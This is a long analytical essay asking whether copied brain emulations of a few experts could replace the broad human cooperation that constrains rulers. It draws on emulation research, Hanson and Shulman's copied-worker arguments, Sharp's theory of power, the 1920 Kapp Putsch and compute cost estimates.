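# Copied expert workforces as a substitute for broad human cooperation

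## Brain emulation and the argument that copies could replace a workforce

Brain emulation is the proposed reproduction of a particular person's brain in software, closely enough that the program would think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The prospect matters politically because software is easy to copy. If engineers could emulate one experienced army officer, they could run a thousand copies of her, and whoever controlled the computers might fill a general staff without persuading anyone else to join it. Rulers have always relied on broad cooperation, meaning the work, obedience, taxes and military service of many people, any of whom can withhold them. A ruler with a copied workforce, meaning many workers copied from a few people, might need much less of that cooperation.

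"Template" refers to both the scanned person and the saved emulation of that person from which an operator makes more workers. A copy is one running instance of the emulation. It starts out identical to its template, then diverges from it and from other copies as their experiences differ. A saved state is a snapshot of an emulation. An operator can start new copies from it a week or ten years later, and they will have no memory of anything in between.

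### From a brain to a program

Neuroscientists can map the brain's structure best, though present methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that begins after death. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron's branches from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

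To simulate a brain, a modeller needs both its wiring diagram and the rules by which each neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. In one of the simplest models, called leaky integrate-and-fire, a neuron's voltage V follows the equation τ·dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I. Incoming current I pushes the voltage up, leakage pulls it back towards a resting level V₀, and when V crosses a threshold the neuron fires and resets. The constants τ and R set how quickly the cell leaks and how strongly it responds. Real neurons differ in these respects and change as the animal learns, so researchers have to record them in living brains, ideally while switching particular cells on and off. Without such recordings, many of the model's constants are guesses. Researchers also use recordings to test the model, since a good one should predict activity that wasn't used to build it.

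The last stage is to run the model inside a simulated or robotic body, which feeds it sensations and carries out its movements.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means available, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

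### The science in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts where neurons signal to one another. *Муха на экране* ("The fly on the screen"), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, gives these figures and explains that the map leaves out the strength of the signal at each synapse, the changes that learning makes there, and the action of chemicals such as dopamine, which can make the same circuit behave differently. The largest volume of human brain mapped at comparable resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. Of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it, people had fully checked 104 when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

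The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original map of the worm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to the same source. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at $100 each the map alone would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace than those of a larval fish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the project, includes a chart on which the cost drops towards $1 per neuron by 2030, with $100 billion marked as the budget threshold for a human connectome. This is a projection, and nobody has offered to do the work at that price.

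A lack of experimental data may be a bigger obstacle than money. Zanichelli and colleagues identify it, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to brain emulation. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once at single-cell resolution. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in *C. elegans*, for minutes or hours, and usually too slowly to detect individual firings. Microscopes can scan dead tissue slowly, but neural activity has to be recorded while the brain is alive, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of large brains to advance far ahead of recordings from them. Anyone emulating a human brain would then have to infer what most neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry, which they list as an unsolved problem.

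The number of neurons in a simulation is a poor guide to progress in brain emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of natural speed. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show a single cell, so the connections between neurons were educated guesses.

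The best-known recent claim of brain emulation came in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when simulated dust collects on it, then walks on and eats. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behaviour accuracy. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is much more modest. Eon connected an existing model of the fly brain, with some 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons wired according to the connectome, to an existing simulated body. The engineers chose by hand how the firing of a few neurons should steer the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate a walking fly, produced the leg movements, and the visual input had little effect on behaviour.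 Hunger, hormones and learning were largely absent. Andregg acknowledged that the fly cannot form long-term memories.

The 91% figure measures how often the underlying brain model's predictions matched experiment, not how well the demonstration performed. Троицкий вариант traces it to a 2024 paper on the model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, in which 91% of 164 tested predictions agreed with experiment. The predictions concerned feeding and antennal grooming. Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. He is also a co-author of the brain emulation survey, and Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that he holds equity in the company.

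Other scientists objected quickly. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington attached a worm's connectome to the same kind of fly body and trained the link between them, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network joined to the body in this way might produce walking, and Shiu concedes that Eon's fly is not a full copy of a fly. The article reports that Eon joined its parts by deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), whereas Eon describes using imitation and hand-set links. Even *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, rejected the label. By mid-October Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper on the demonstration.

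Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested Turaga's objection in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, using a different connectome, of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They left its 172,433 model neurons untrained and linked the network to a body with two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. In arenas cluttered with walls, the simulated flies reached 95% of 32 odour sources. The figure fell to 18% when the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, while preserving each neuron's number of connections. At least in this preprint, then, the measured wiring does account for some behaviours, though not others. Of 15 pathways with a known function, seven met the criteria set in advance. Steering towards a smell is also something that every fly does, whereas a ruler would want a template for the things that one person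 has spent decades learning.

Forecasts for emulating a human brain are correspondingly long. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported scientists' estimates that full emulation would take three to eight years for a zebrafish or fruit fly brain and probably a few decades for a human one. These scientists are close to the field, which has fewer than 500 full members by Zanichelli and colleagues' count, and their estimates assume an enormous increase in spending.

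### Why a digital twin is not a copy of a person

The phrase "digital twin" makes some projects sound closer to completion than they are. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan, announced in November 2026, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model may become very good at predicting how brains respond, but it would not reproduce any one of those people. Functional MRI, one of the plan's main instruments, measures blood flow and oxygen and cannot resolve single neurons. If one volunteer were a gifted bridge engineer, the plan would not capture the neural connections that hold her knowledge of bridges.

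A digital twin built from finer data has a similar limit. Stanford Medicine describes a model of the mouse visual cortex, trained on recordings made while mice watched film clips, that predicts how tens of thousands of neurons will respond to new videos. The model is useful for experiments, but it simulates only one brain region's responses, not a whole mouse with a history.

The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* uses "digital twin" more strictly, only for a model of one specific individual that is kept up to date with new measurements of the living brain. Such a model is closer to a template, but the Warwick researchers say it can be only as faithful as the measurements behind it, and they consider a synapse-by-synapse map of a human brain far from technically or economically feasible at present. They propose combining fine maps of small regions with statistical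 maps and whole-brain MRI, which means most of an individual's wiring would have to be inferred.

### Hanson and Shulman on copied workers

The idea of copied workers is much older than the fly maps. The economist Robin Hanson set it out in "If Uploads Come First" (1994), where "upload" means an emulated person. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, draws an economic argument from that essay and Hanson's later work. If a skilled emulation can earn more than it costs to rent the computer it runs on, it is profitable to keep making copies. Each copy pushes wages down and computing prices up, until an emulation earns just enough to pay for its hardware. Shulman also credits the 1994 essay with the idea that, if what matters to a person is psychological similarity, deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy made the night before might be no worse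 than waking up with no memory of an evening's drinking.

Shulman extended the idea from the labour market to government. He describes the "superorganism", a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He expects competition to favour such groups because an emulation that accepts deletion can be copied for a single task and deleted afterwards. A saved state keeps its loyalties along with its skills, and Shulman writes that a government could run billions of copies from one such state to fill "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". Because the copies accept deletion, the government could replace each one with a fresh copy from the same saved state after a short period of work, before its opinions could drift. He adds that each of the other residents might have one such copy watching them.

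Shulman did not think tyranny was inevitable, since the same apparatus could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, a liberal democratic constitution, or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". This was conjecture in 2010 and still is. He reasoned from what software permits and offered no evidence about how emulated people would behave. He cited a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom as suggesting that emulation might be feasible by mid-century, which is close to the more optimistic estimates as of 2026.

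### The argument in numbered premises

The argument below combines Shulman's picture of a copied bureaucracy with something he does not discuss, which is what soldiers and officials could achieve by refusing to cooperate when a state had to recruit them one by one.

1. **The need for many people constrains rulers.** Soldiers, officials and producers can refuse, leave or work badly, and a ruler who depends on them has to take some account of what they will put up with.
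2. **Copies could do that work.** An emulation close enough to a competent official would do the official's job, whether or not it is conscious.
3. **A few templates suffice.** Copying multiplies only the people already scanned, so a small group of them must hold enough of the skills that a state and its economy use.
4. **Machines can do the physical work.** Copies are software, and somebody or something still has to unload the ships and repair the power lines.
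5. **The copies stay obedient.** Otherwise the ruler has exchanged one set of people who can refuse for another.
6. **So the constraint weakens.** A ruler who controls the copies needs the cooperation of fewer people and can afford to disregard more of them.

Each premise can fail separately. The first is a claim about politics, and historical evidence bears on it directly. If rulers are restrained mainly by something other than their need for human cooperation, such as rival states, then copies would free them from little, however well they worked. Premises 2 to 5 concern a technology that does not exist, and all of them assume that a human can be emulated. Even if that is possible, a government might have excellent copied analysts and still depend on the crews who keep its ports open. It might have robots for the ports but need ten thousand different templates to run the country, each a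 person who could set terms before being scanned. Or it might get every skill it needs from a dozen people, but find that its copies refuse to fire on a crowd because the officer it scanned would have refused.

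## What rulers need from the people they rule

The idea that rulers depend on many people, any of whom can refuse them, dates back at least to the 1540s, when Étienne de La Boétie, a French student of about eighteen, wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, an essay against tyranny. La Boétie wanted to know how one man could dominate a million. He reasoned that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, so the eyes that spy for him, the arms that beat his subjects and the feet that trample their cities must belong to the subjects themselves. They can therefore free themselves without attacking him, if they stop helping him: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

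La Boétie also described who does the helping. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear. Six hundred profit under those six, and the six hundred promote six thousand more, who govern the provinces and handle the money. Below them hang a hundred thousand, even millions, who each get something out of the arrangement. He thought this chain of beneficiaries protected a tyrant far better than armed guards, and claimed that more Roman emperors died at the hands of their own archers than escaped danger with their help. (Selectorate theory, which a later section takes up, turns a similar picture into a formal model.)

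Two centuries later Hume reached a similar view in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so the few who govern have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant people's beliefs that the government serves the general interest, that it has a right to power, and that property belongs to those who hold it. Fear is secondary, because a tyrant can overpower only a few people by his own strength, and the rest fear him only if they expect others to obey him. Even an emperor who could drive his unarmed subjects like animals had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

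Opinion in this sense is a weaker condition than consent. In "Of the Original Contract", Hume disagreed with philosophers who held that long-established governments still rest on a promise by their subjects. A guard who obeys because he expects the other guards to obey helps keep the government in power, whether or not he ever agreed to it.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned these ideas into a practical theory for strikers and protesters. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority (people's belief that the ruler has a right to command), human resources (the number of people who obey and help), those people's skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology, material resources, and sanctions (the punishments a ruler can inflict). All six come from the society, and people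 can withhold them. In a passage that the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016) reproduces, the theory starts from the premise that a ruler has no more power in his own body and mind than anyone else.

Brain emulation would make that premise false. A ruler who had himself scanned could run ten thousand copies of his own mind. The copies would supply two of Sharp's six sources of power, human resources and skills. They would not make the public believe in the ruler's right to command, though he might then have less need of that belief. Sharp writes that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to the number of people who disobey, the extent of the institutions that refuse, and how much the rulers depend on them. Resistance movements usually try to increase the first two, but copies would reduce the ruler's dependence on the people and institutions that disobey.

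### Force, administration and production

Sharp's list mixes the things a ruler needs with people's reasons for supplying them. A simpler way to see what copies might replace is to look at the work a ruler needs done, most of which is force, administration or production.

Rulers need force, which means soldiers and police who will act against their opponents. Soldiers and police can mutiny, but they can also work slowly and make few arrests. If a crowd is already outside the palace, such refusal weakens the ruler within hours. Rulers usually respond by sending for other troops. La Boétie, drawing on Xenophon, noted that bad kings hired foreigners because they dared not arm people they had wronged. Bringing in other troops works while the refusal is local, but if most units are refusing, nobody is left to arrest the mutineers.

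Officials, clerks, judges and bankers provide administration. When they stop, the effect takes days to appear, as orders fail to arrive and the troops' wages fall due. A ruler can dismiss them and appoint others, but the replacements are usually less competent. Sharp adds that the more extensive and detailed a ruler's control is, the more assistance it takes. A government that watches everyone therefore needs far more clerks than one that only collects taxes, and this has limited tyranny. Carl Shulman describes a scenario with one copied watcher for every resident, which would remove that limit.

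Production covers food, power, transport and the goods that a ruler taxes or uses. Strikes take effect at very different speeds. People in a city notice within the hour when power workers walk out, but a tax strike may not affect the treasury for months. The ruler can bring in replacements, threaten the strikers or wait, because strikers also need food. But compulsion takes many soldiers and officials, and Sharp argues that grudging outward compliance is never enough for a ruler.

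A ruler who meets refusal in one of these three areas normally uses the other two to respond. In Berlin in 1920, a new government met refusal in all three within a week.

### The Kapp Putsch, March 1920

Under pressure from the Allies, the German government ordered the Free Corps, right-wing volunteer units left over from the fighting after the First World War, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, responded by sending one of these units, the Ehrhardt Brigade, to seize the capital and make Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official, chancellor. Arnold Brecht, then a senior official in the Chancellery, recalls in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966) that all but one of the generals advised against resisting. General von Seeckt's reason was that the German army does not shoot at the German army. The ministers left before dawn on Saturday 13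 March, going first to Dresden and then to Stuttgart, and Kapp took Berlin without a fight.

Kapp had trouble with the administration from the start. Brecht remembered that decrees without an official stamp had looked unconvincing after the 1918 revolution, so he put the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. A man then came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether Brecht would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, and left with the stamps. According to *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*, an excerpt from Sharp's *Politics of Nonviolent Action*, Kapp's daughter arrived that day to draft the new regime's manifesto but found no typist or typewriter, so it missed the Sunday papers. The historian David Clay Large, in *Kapp Putsch*, says the rebels took three days to find someone to type it. Some cabinet posts stayed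 empty throughout, and officials in the government grain bureau threatened to strike unless Kapp stepped down.

Kapp asked the Reichsbank, the central bank, for ten million marks, but its officers turned him down because the request lacked an authorised signature, which every undersecretary in the ministries had refused to give. According to Sharp, the cashier rejected Kapp's own signature as worthless, even though Kapp's troops occupied the city. Kapp told Captain Ehrhardt to take the money by force, but Large writes that Ehrhardt said he was an officer, not a bank robber, and refused.

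The strike began before most people had heard the call for it. Brecht had given the government's appeal to the press on Saturday morning, and many factories were closed by noon. The Global Nonviolent Action Database dates the general strike from Sunday the 14th, while the published edition of Brecht's account dates it from Monday the 15th, the first ordinary working day. German History in Documents and Images records that on Monday traffic stopped in Berlin and the electricity, gas and water failed. The unions had exempted the waterworks from the strike. Over three days, more than 12 million workers walked out across the country.

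The rebels tried most of the responses available to a ruler. When they occupied two pro-government newspapers, every printer in Berlin walked out within the hour. They censored the telegraph, whose clerks had stopped obeying them. On Monday they decreed the death penalty for strike leaders and pickets, but the strike spread to almost the whole railway network. They sent replacement workers from the Technical Emergency Corps to restore water and power, but crowds fought them. Some of the rebels wanted to shoot the union leaders. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, Kapp and Lüttwitz were unwilling to turn the army on the people of Berlin, and most of the troops had by then lost hope in them. A battalion mutinied on Tuesday night. On Wednesday the Security Police demanded Kapp's resignation, and by six that evening the putsch was over, less than five days after it began.

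Historians disagree about who deserves credit for Kapp's defeat. Large calls it a myth that Berlin's workers saved the republic single-handedly, and thinks the conservative bureaucrats and the army leaders who declined to assist Kapp were just as crucial. Brecht equally credits the workers, the loyalty of most state secretaries and the shallowness of the whole venture. Because everyone refused at once, this case cannot show how much each refusal mattered. Refusal probably also worked faster than it usually would, because Kapp was inept and had only just arrived, whereas a government twenty years in office would already have its own staff.

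### Which of them a copy could have replaced

Suppose Kapp had brought a few thousand copies of a competent and willing official, and Berlin's offices had run on computer networks. (A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, which a later section discusses, asks much the same about AI agents.)

| Who refused in 1920 | What copies could have done | What Kapp would still have lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Typists and press staff | Written and published the manifesto in minutes | Readers who took it seriously |
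| Ministry officials | Drafted decrees and kept the files moving | Other offices' acceptance that the decrees bound them |
| Reichsbank officers | Run the payment system, given access to it | Soldiers and shopkeepers willing to take the money |
| Telegraph clerks | Routed and censored messages | Very little, while the lines and the power held |
| Prospective ministers | Given expert advice | Names that the public knew and trusted |
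| Power and railway workers | Staffed control rooms, perhaps driven trains | Hands to move coal and mend lines |
| Soldiers and police | Planned operations and directed units | Bodies, human or robotic, on the street corners |

Copies would have helped Kapp most with administrative work, which mattered a good deal in 1920. But the bank refused him ten million marks because the cashier denied that he was entitled to the money, not because the cashier didn't know how to pay it out. A thousand copied undersecretaries would have had no more authority to sign for it than Kapp did. Copies that controlled the bank's ledger could have released the money without a signature, but whoever was offered it would then have had to decide whether Kapp had the right to spend it.

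Recognition is a much smaller obstacle for a ruler who already holds office lawfully and can appoint copies by decree. Brecht makes a related point about his colleagues. In 1920, loyalty to the constitutional president gave them a reason to refuse Kapp. From 1932, the president himself appointed Papen and later Hitler as chancellor, so the same loyalty gave them a reason to obey.

It also matters whom the ruler copies. During the Kapp Putsch of 1920, Arnold Brecht, an official in the Reich Chancellery, refused to work for the putschists and took the official stamps with him when he left. A copy of Brecht would have known how to run the Chancellery, but it would presumably have refused too.

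Unlike Kapp's human followers, copied officials would have needed computers to run on, and during the strike Berlin had no electricity on Monday. The power workers could have shut down his whole civil service along with the trams. Backup generators would have kept the copies running until he needed somebody to deliver fuel. A ruler with copied officials might therefore need far fewer people than Kapp did, but depend on those few much more heavily.

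### How often refusal works

Advocates of civil resistance often cite the Kapp Putsch, so it is a poor guide to the average case. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the best-known attempt to find the average, covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede, and classes each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. It counts a campaign as successful if the campaign achieved its stated goal within about a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

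Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the greater success of nonviolent campaigns mostly to their size. The average nonviolent campaign had around 200,000 participants and the average violent one around 50,000. Larger crowds include more people whom the ruler needs and more relatives and neighbours of the soldiers sent to disperse them. Chenoweth and Stephan found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected, and that large nonviolent campaigns were better at causing defections. Copied soldiers might have no relatives in the crowd, or they might remember relatives there from before they were scanned.

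The comparison may be biased by selection. The data include only campaigns that attracted at least 1,000 people, and nonviolent movements may grow that large mainly where the government is already weak. Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for features such as regime type and the state's capabilities, but no set of controls can capture everything that potential protesters know about their own government.

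The success rate has since fallen. In a 2020 article, "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance", Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65% in the 1990s. Only 8% of violent campaigns had succeeded. She argued that governments had learned to respond more cleverly and that movements had changed. At its peak, the average campaign drew 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% in the 2010s, and movements relied more on street demonstrations than on strikes. Unlike a strike, a march on a Sunday doesn't withhold work that a ruler needs. If movements were already losing leverage over rulers before workers could be copied, copies would add to that trend.

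In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh studied why soldiers join or resist coups, using data on attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and interviews with participants in Ghana's many coups. He found that most soldiers cared less about the plotters' cause than about ending up on the winning side without having to fight their comrades. Each soldier therefore tries to guess what the others will do. Successful plotters make the result look settled, typically by seizing the radio station and broadcasting as though they had already won. Kapp could not get his manifesto into the Sunday papers, and several garrisons waited to see what would happen. On the Tuesday, a government aeroplane dropped leaflets over Berlin headed "The Collapse of the Military Dictatorship". The first battalion mutinied that night, though it isn't known whether the leaflets caused it.

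If Singh is right, copied soldiers would behave differently from human ones even if they were no more obedient, because copies started from the same saved state and given the same briefing would have unusually good grounds for predicting one another. A plotter or a loyal government that won over one copy could expect the rest to follow without any broadcast. An order that one copy found intolerable might also lead every copy to abandon the ruler on the same day. This is conjecture, and the effect would weaken as the copies' experiences diverged.

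### Regimes that last without consent

Many hated governments survive for decades, which is hard to explain if power rests on consent. La Boétie saw this difficulty and blamed habit. He argued that people born under tyranny obey without regret, and that tyrants keep them docile with festivals and free food. He also thought that a people could free themselves simply by deciding to. That is plainly untrue for any one person, since a peasant who refuses alone to serve goes to prison and the tyrant stays in power.

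Cooperation, as Sharp uses the word, does not require approval, so a clerk who loathes the regime but still files its papers is cooperating with it. Where subjects have no organisations of their own, a ruler can deal with them one at a time, and they can refuse together in theory but not in practice. German workers in 1920, by contrast, had trade unions that could stop the country in a weekend. Copying experts would also weaken such organisations, because an association of civil servants can threaten little once the state employs hardly any.

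If all obedience counts as cooperation, the survival of any regime confirms the theory that rulers depend on the cooperation of the people they rule. To test the theory, we need to specify whose refusal would bring down a particular ruler, and how soon. The general public often turns out to have much less power than the theory first suggests. Many rulers have needed only a paid or frightened minority, and some have used slave soldiers or oil revenue to replace much of what their own subjects might have withheld. Copied experts would take little leverage away from peasants whom the ruler never needed, because those peasants had little to begin with.

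The soldiers, clerks and engineers whose refusal matters to a ruler would lose a lot if copied experts replaced them, and so would anyone who relies on them to refuse. The strikers in Berlin were themselves a threat to Kapp, but they were safer from being shot partly because he could not count on his troops.

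## How one scanned expert becomes a workforce

Suppose engineers have scanned and emulated a woman who spent twenty years keeping a national electricity grid running. Her government now has one worker, who needs a lot of hardware to run. To turn her into a workforce, the government would have to train the emulation for a particular job, save its state, start many copies, end or retire them as they tire, and replace them with new copies from the same saved state. Nobody has done any of this, so every claim about how productive the copies would be is a forecast. Estimates of the hardware costs are a little less speculative, because researchers have already run crude models with as many neurons as a human brain.

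### From one scan to many workers

Because scanning destroys the brain, an operator gets one attempt at each template. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting an economy staffed by emulations, Hanson (2016) expects the first people scanned to be at the height of their careers. He expects later scans to be of young people, because they learn better.

The emulated engineer would need a simulated body and a virtual office. She would also need training, since she knows the grid only as it was on the day of her scan. Copying helps with the training too. Shulman imagines giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of teaching, testing them all and building the next generation from the best performers. Hanson adds that employers would want ability to vary widely among trainees and very little among workers, because one outstanding trainee could be copied to fill the whole workforce. *The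 Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), a blog post that credits Shulman with most of its ideas, points out that such trials would have very little noise, because the treatment and control groups would be copies of the same person. Shulman allows that some methods would work only because of the peculiarities of one template, so the results might not help with anyone else.

When a trainee has done well, the operator saves her state on a morning when she is rested and knows the job. Every copy started from this state remembers the same morning but gets different work. One deals with a failed transformer in the north while another plans next winter's maintenance. Hanson calls a copy a "spur" if it starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires by the end of that day. He expects spurs to do most of the work, often in tasks that take about an hour.

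An operator who doesn't want to delete a copy can retire it by running it slowly. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a retired copy running at a thousandth of human speed would cost about a thousandth as much as one working at human speed.

### Where the extra output comes from

A government that wants 20,000 grid engineers today has to train 20,000 people. If each needs ten years of full-time study and practice, or about 20,000 hours, the total is 400 million hours. With copies, the government would train one engineer and make 20,000 copies of her, which works out to one hour of training per copy. It would also save time whenever the job changed. After a new safety law, one copy could spend a month learning the rules, and the whole workforce could start from her saved state the next morning.

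People also work much better at some hours than at others. Shulman lists fatigue, recent distractions and boredom among the causes, and cites research on rest breaks from computer work and on medical errors during extended shifts. An operator who regularly saved an emulation's state could find the moment when the emulation worked best and start every job from there. If a job outlasted this peak, one copy could study the job, and the operator could save that copy's state and start further copies from it to do the parts. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

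Hanson is more cautious. He estimates that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three, and notes that they would lose the chance to learn from their work. If one copy discovers that a certain make of switch fails in freezing fog, she can leave a note, but her successors will not have seen the failure and will be no quicker at spotting the next one. An operator would probably need to keep a few copies running for months to gain experience, and occasionally replace the saved state with one of theirs.

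Whole teams could be copied as well as individuals. If twelve emulations had worked together for a year, an operator could save all twelve at once and run a thousand copies of the team. Each member would already know whom to ask about what and whose estimates tend to be far too low. Hanson expects work in high demand to usually be done by such teams, whose members would start together, socialise mostly with one another and end or retire together. A government that copied a good office this way would avoid the months a new one usually takes to become useful, but every copy would inherit the original's bad habits.

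### What "tireless" means

An accurate emulation would get tired, because fatigue is part of how a brain works. After sixteen hours awake, the emulated engineer would be as slow and careless as the original would be. But an operator can replace a tired copy with a fresh one on the same hardware, so the work can continue for all 168 hours of the week even though no single copy works longer than a shift.

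Engineers might try to remove the tiredness. Shulman considers software changes that mimic drugs or neurosurgery, but expects most to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. Hanson assumes that only a limited set of tweaks would be useful, because brains are complex and poorly understood. Today's simple brain models never tire, but they leave out much of the brain's chemistry, and nobody knows what else an emulation would lose without it.

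### A million copies from fifty people

An operator with 50 templates who runs 20,000 copies of each at ordinary human speed has a million copies working at any moment. If the operator replaces copies as they tire, they work 168 million hours a week, as much as about 4.2 million people working 40 hours each. For comparison, Britain's civil service employs roughly half a million people. The next section considers whether 50 people have enough different skills to be useful.

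Multiplying the 4.2 million by Hanson's factor of two or three would count the extra working hours twice. Hanson suggests that ordinary emulations might work 12 hours a day, or 84 hours over a seven-day week, so working all 168 hours already doubles the output. The only gain left to count is the advantage of a fresh mind over a tired one, which nobody has measured for an emulation.

Handovers between shifts would reduce the total. If each copy lasts one hour and spends the first ten minutes reading its predecessor's notes, the workforce loses a sixth of its time and falls to the equivalent of 3.5 million people. With eight-hour shifts, the same ten minutes take up only about 2% of the time, but the copies are tired by the end. The best shift length would depend on how much each job requires a worker to remember.

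One-hour shifts would also mean starting and ending 168 million copies a week. If retired copies ran at a thousandth of human speed, each week's retirees would need as much computing as 168,000 working copies, so within six weeks the retired would use as much as the entire workforce. An operator could delay that point for over a century by slowing retirees to a millionth of human speed, but they would then experience less than a minute of life per year.

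### The hardware bill

How many copies a government can afford depends mainly on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows. The usual measure of computing power is FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations a machine performs per second. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom gave figures for a human brain ranging from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s.

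According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in the roadmap's workshop considered three levels of detail the most plausible. The least demanding, a spiking network that tracks when each neuron fires and how strongly it affects others, requires 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Adding the ion channels and voltages along each neuron's branches raises this to 10²², and adding the chemicals inside its compartments raises it to 10²⁵.

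The roadmap also forecast when a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each level. Its table, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, gives 2019 for the spiking network if supercomputer trends held, and 2042 if progress followed ordinary computers. The earlier date was far too optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues put the supercomputer El Capitan at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and the typical cost of a machine in its class at $600 million.

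*State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human-scale brain model needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude for computation. Most of it goes into updating synapses, and a human brain has something like 100 trillion of them. Updating each one 10,000 times a second takes 10¹⁸ updates a second in total. At about ten operations per update, that comes to 10¹⁹ operations a second.

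Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical capacity of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, built by the AI company xAI in 2024, at just over 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. Dividing the cluster's capacity by the computing power one copy needs to run at ordinary human speed gives the number of copies it could run at once. This generously assumes that every chip is always busy.

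| Level of detail | FLOP/s per copy | H100 chips per copy | Copies on 100,000 chips | Chips for a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure in the 2008 roadmap | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Spiking network (2008) | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 100 | 1 billion |
| Human-scale estimate (2025) | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 10 | 10 billion |
| Ion channels and voltages (2008) | 10²² | 10 million | None: one copy needs 100 clusters | 10 trillion |
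| Cell chemistry (2008) | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | None: one copy needs 100,000 clusters | 10 quadrillion |

Newer chips are faster and some clusters are now bigger, but a cluster ten times as powerful would move each row by only one power of ten, and the rows span ten. The fifty-template workforce fits in ten data centres in the top row, while no government could afford to run even one clerk in the bottom row.

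Memory limits lower the 2025 estimate. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so a copy that needs 1 to 3 petabytes would fill 12,500 to 37,500 of them, and the cluster could hold only two to eight copies. Working round the clock, those copies would replace between 8 and 34 full-time people.

Moving data between chips is also a constraint. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons, identifies memory and communication as a bigger bottleneck than computation. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on China's LineShine supercomputer. The model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. At 576 gigabytes a node, that is about 2.7 petabytes, close to the top of the 2025 estimate. On 18,432 nodes, the simulation sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly 1% of their theoretical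 peak.

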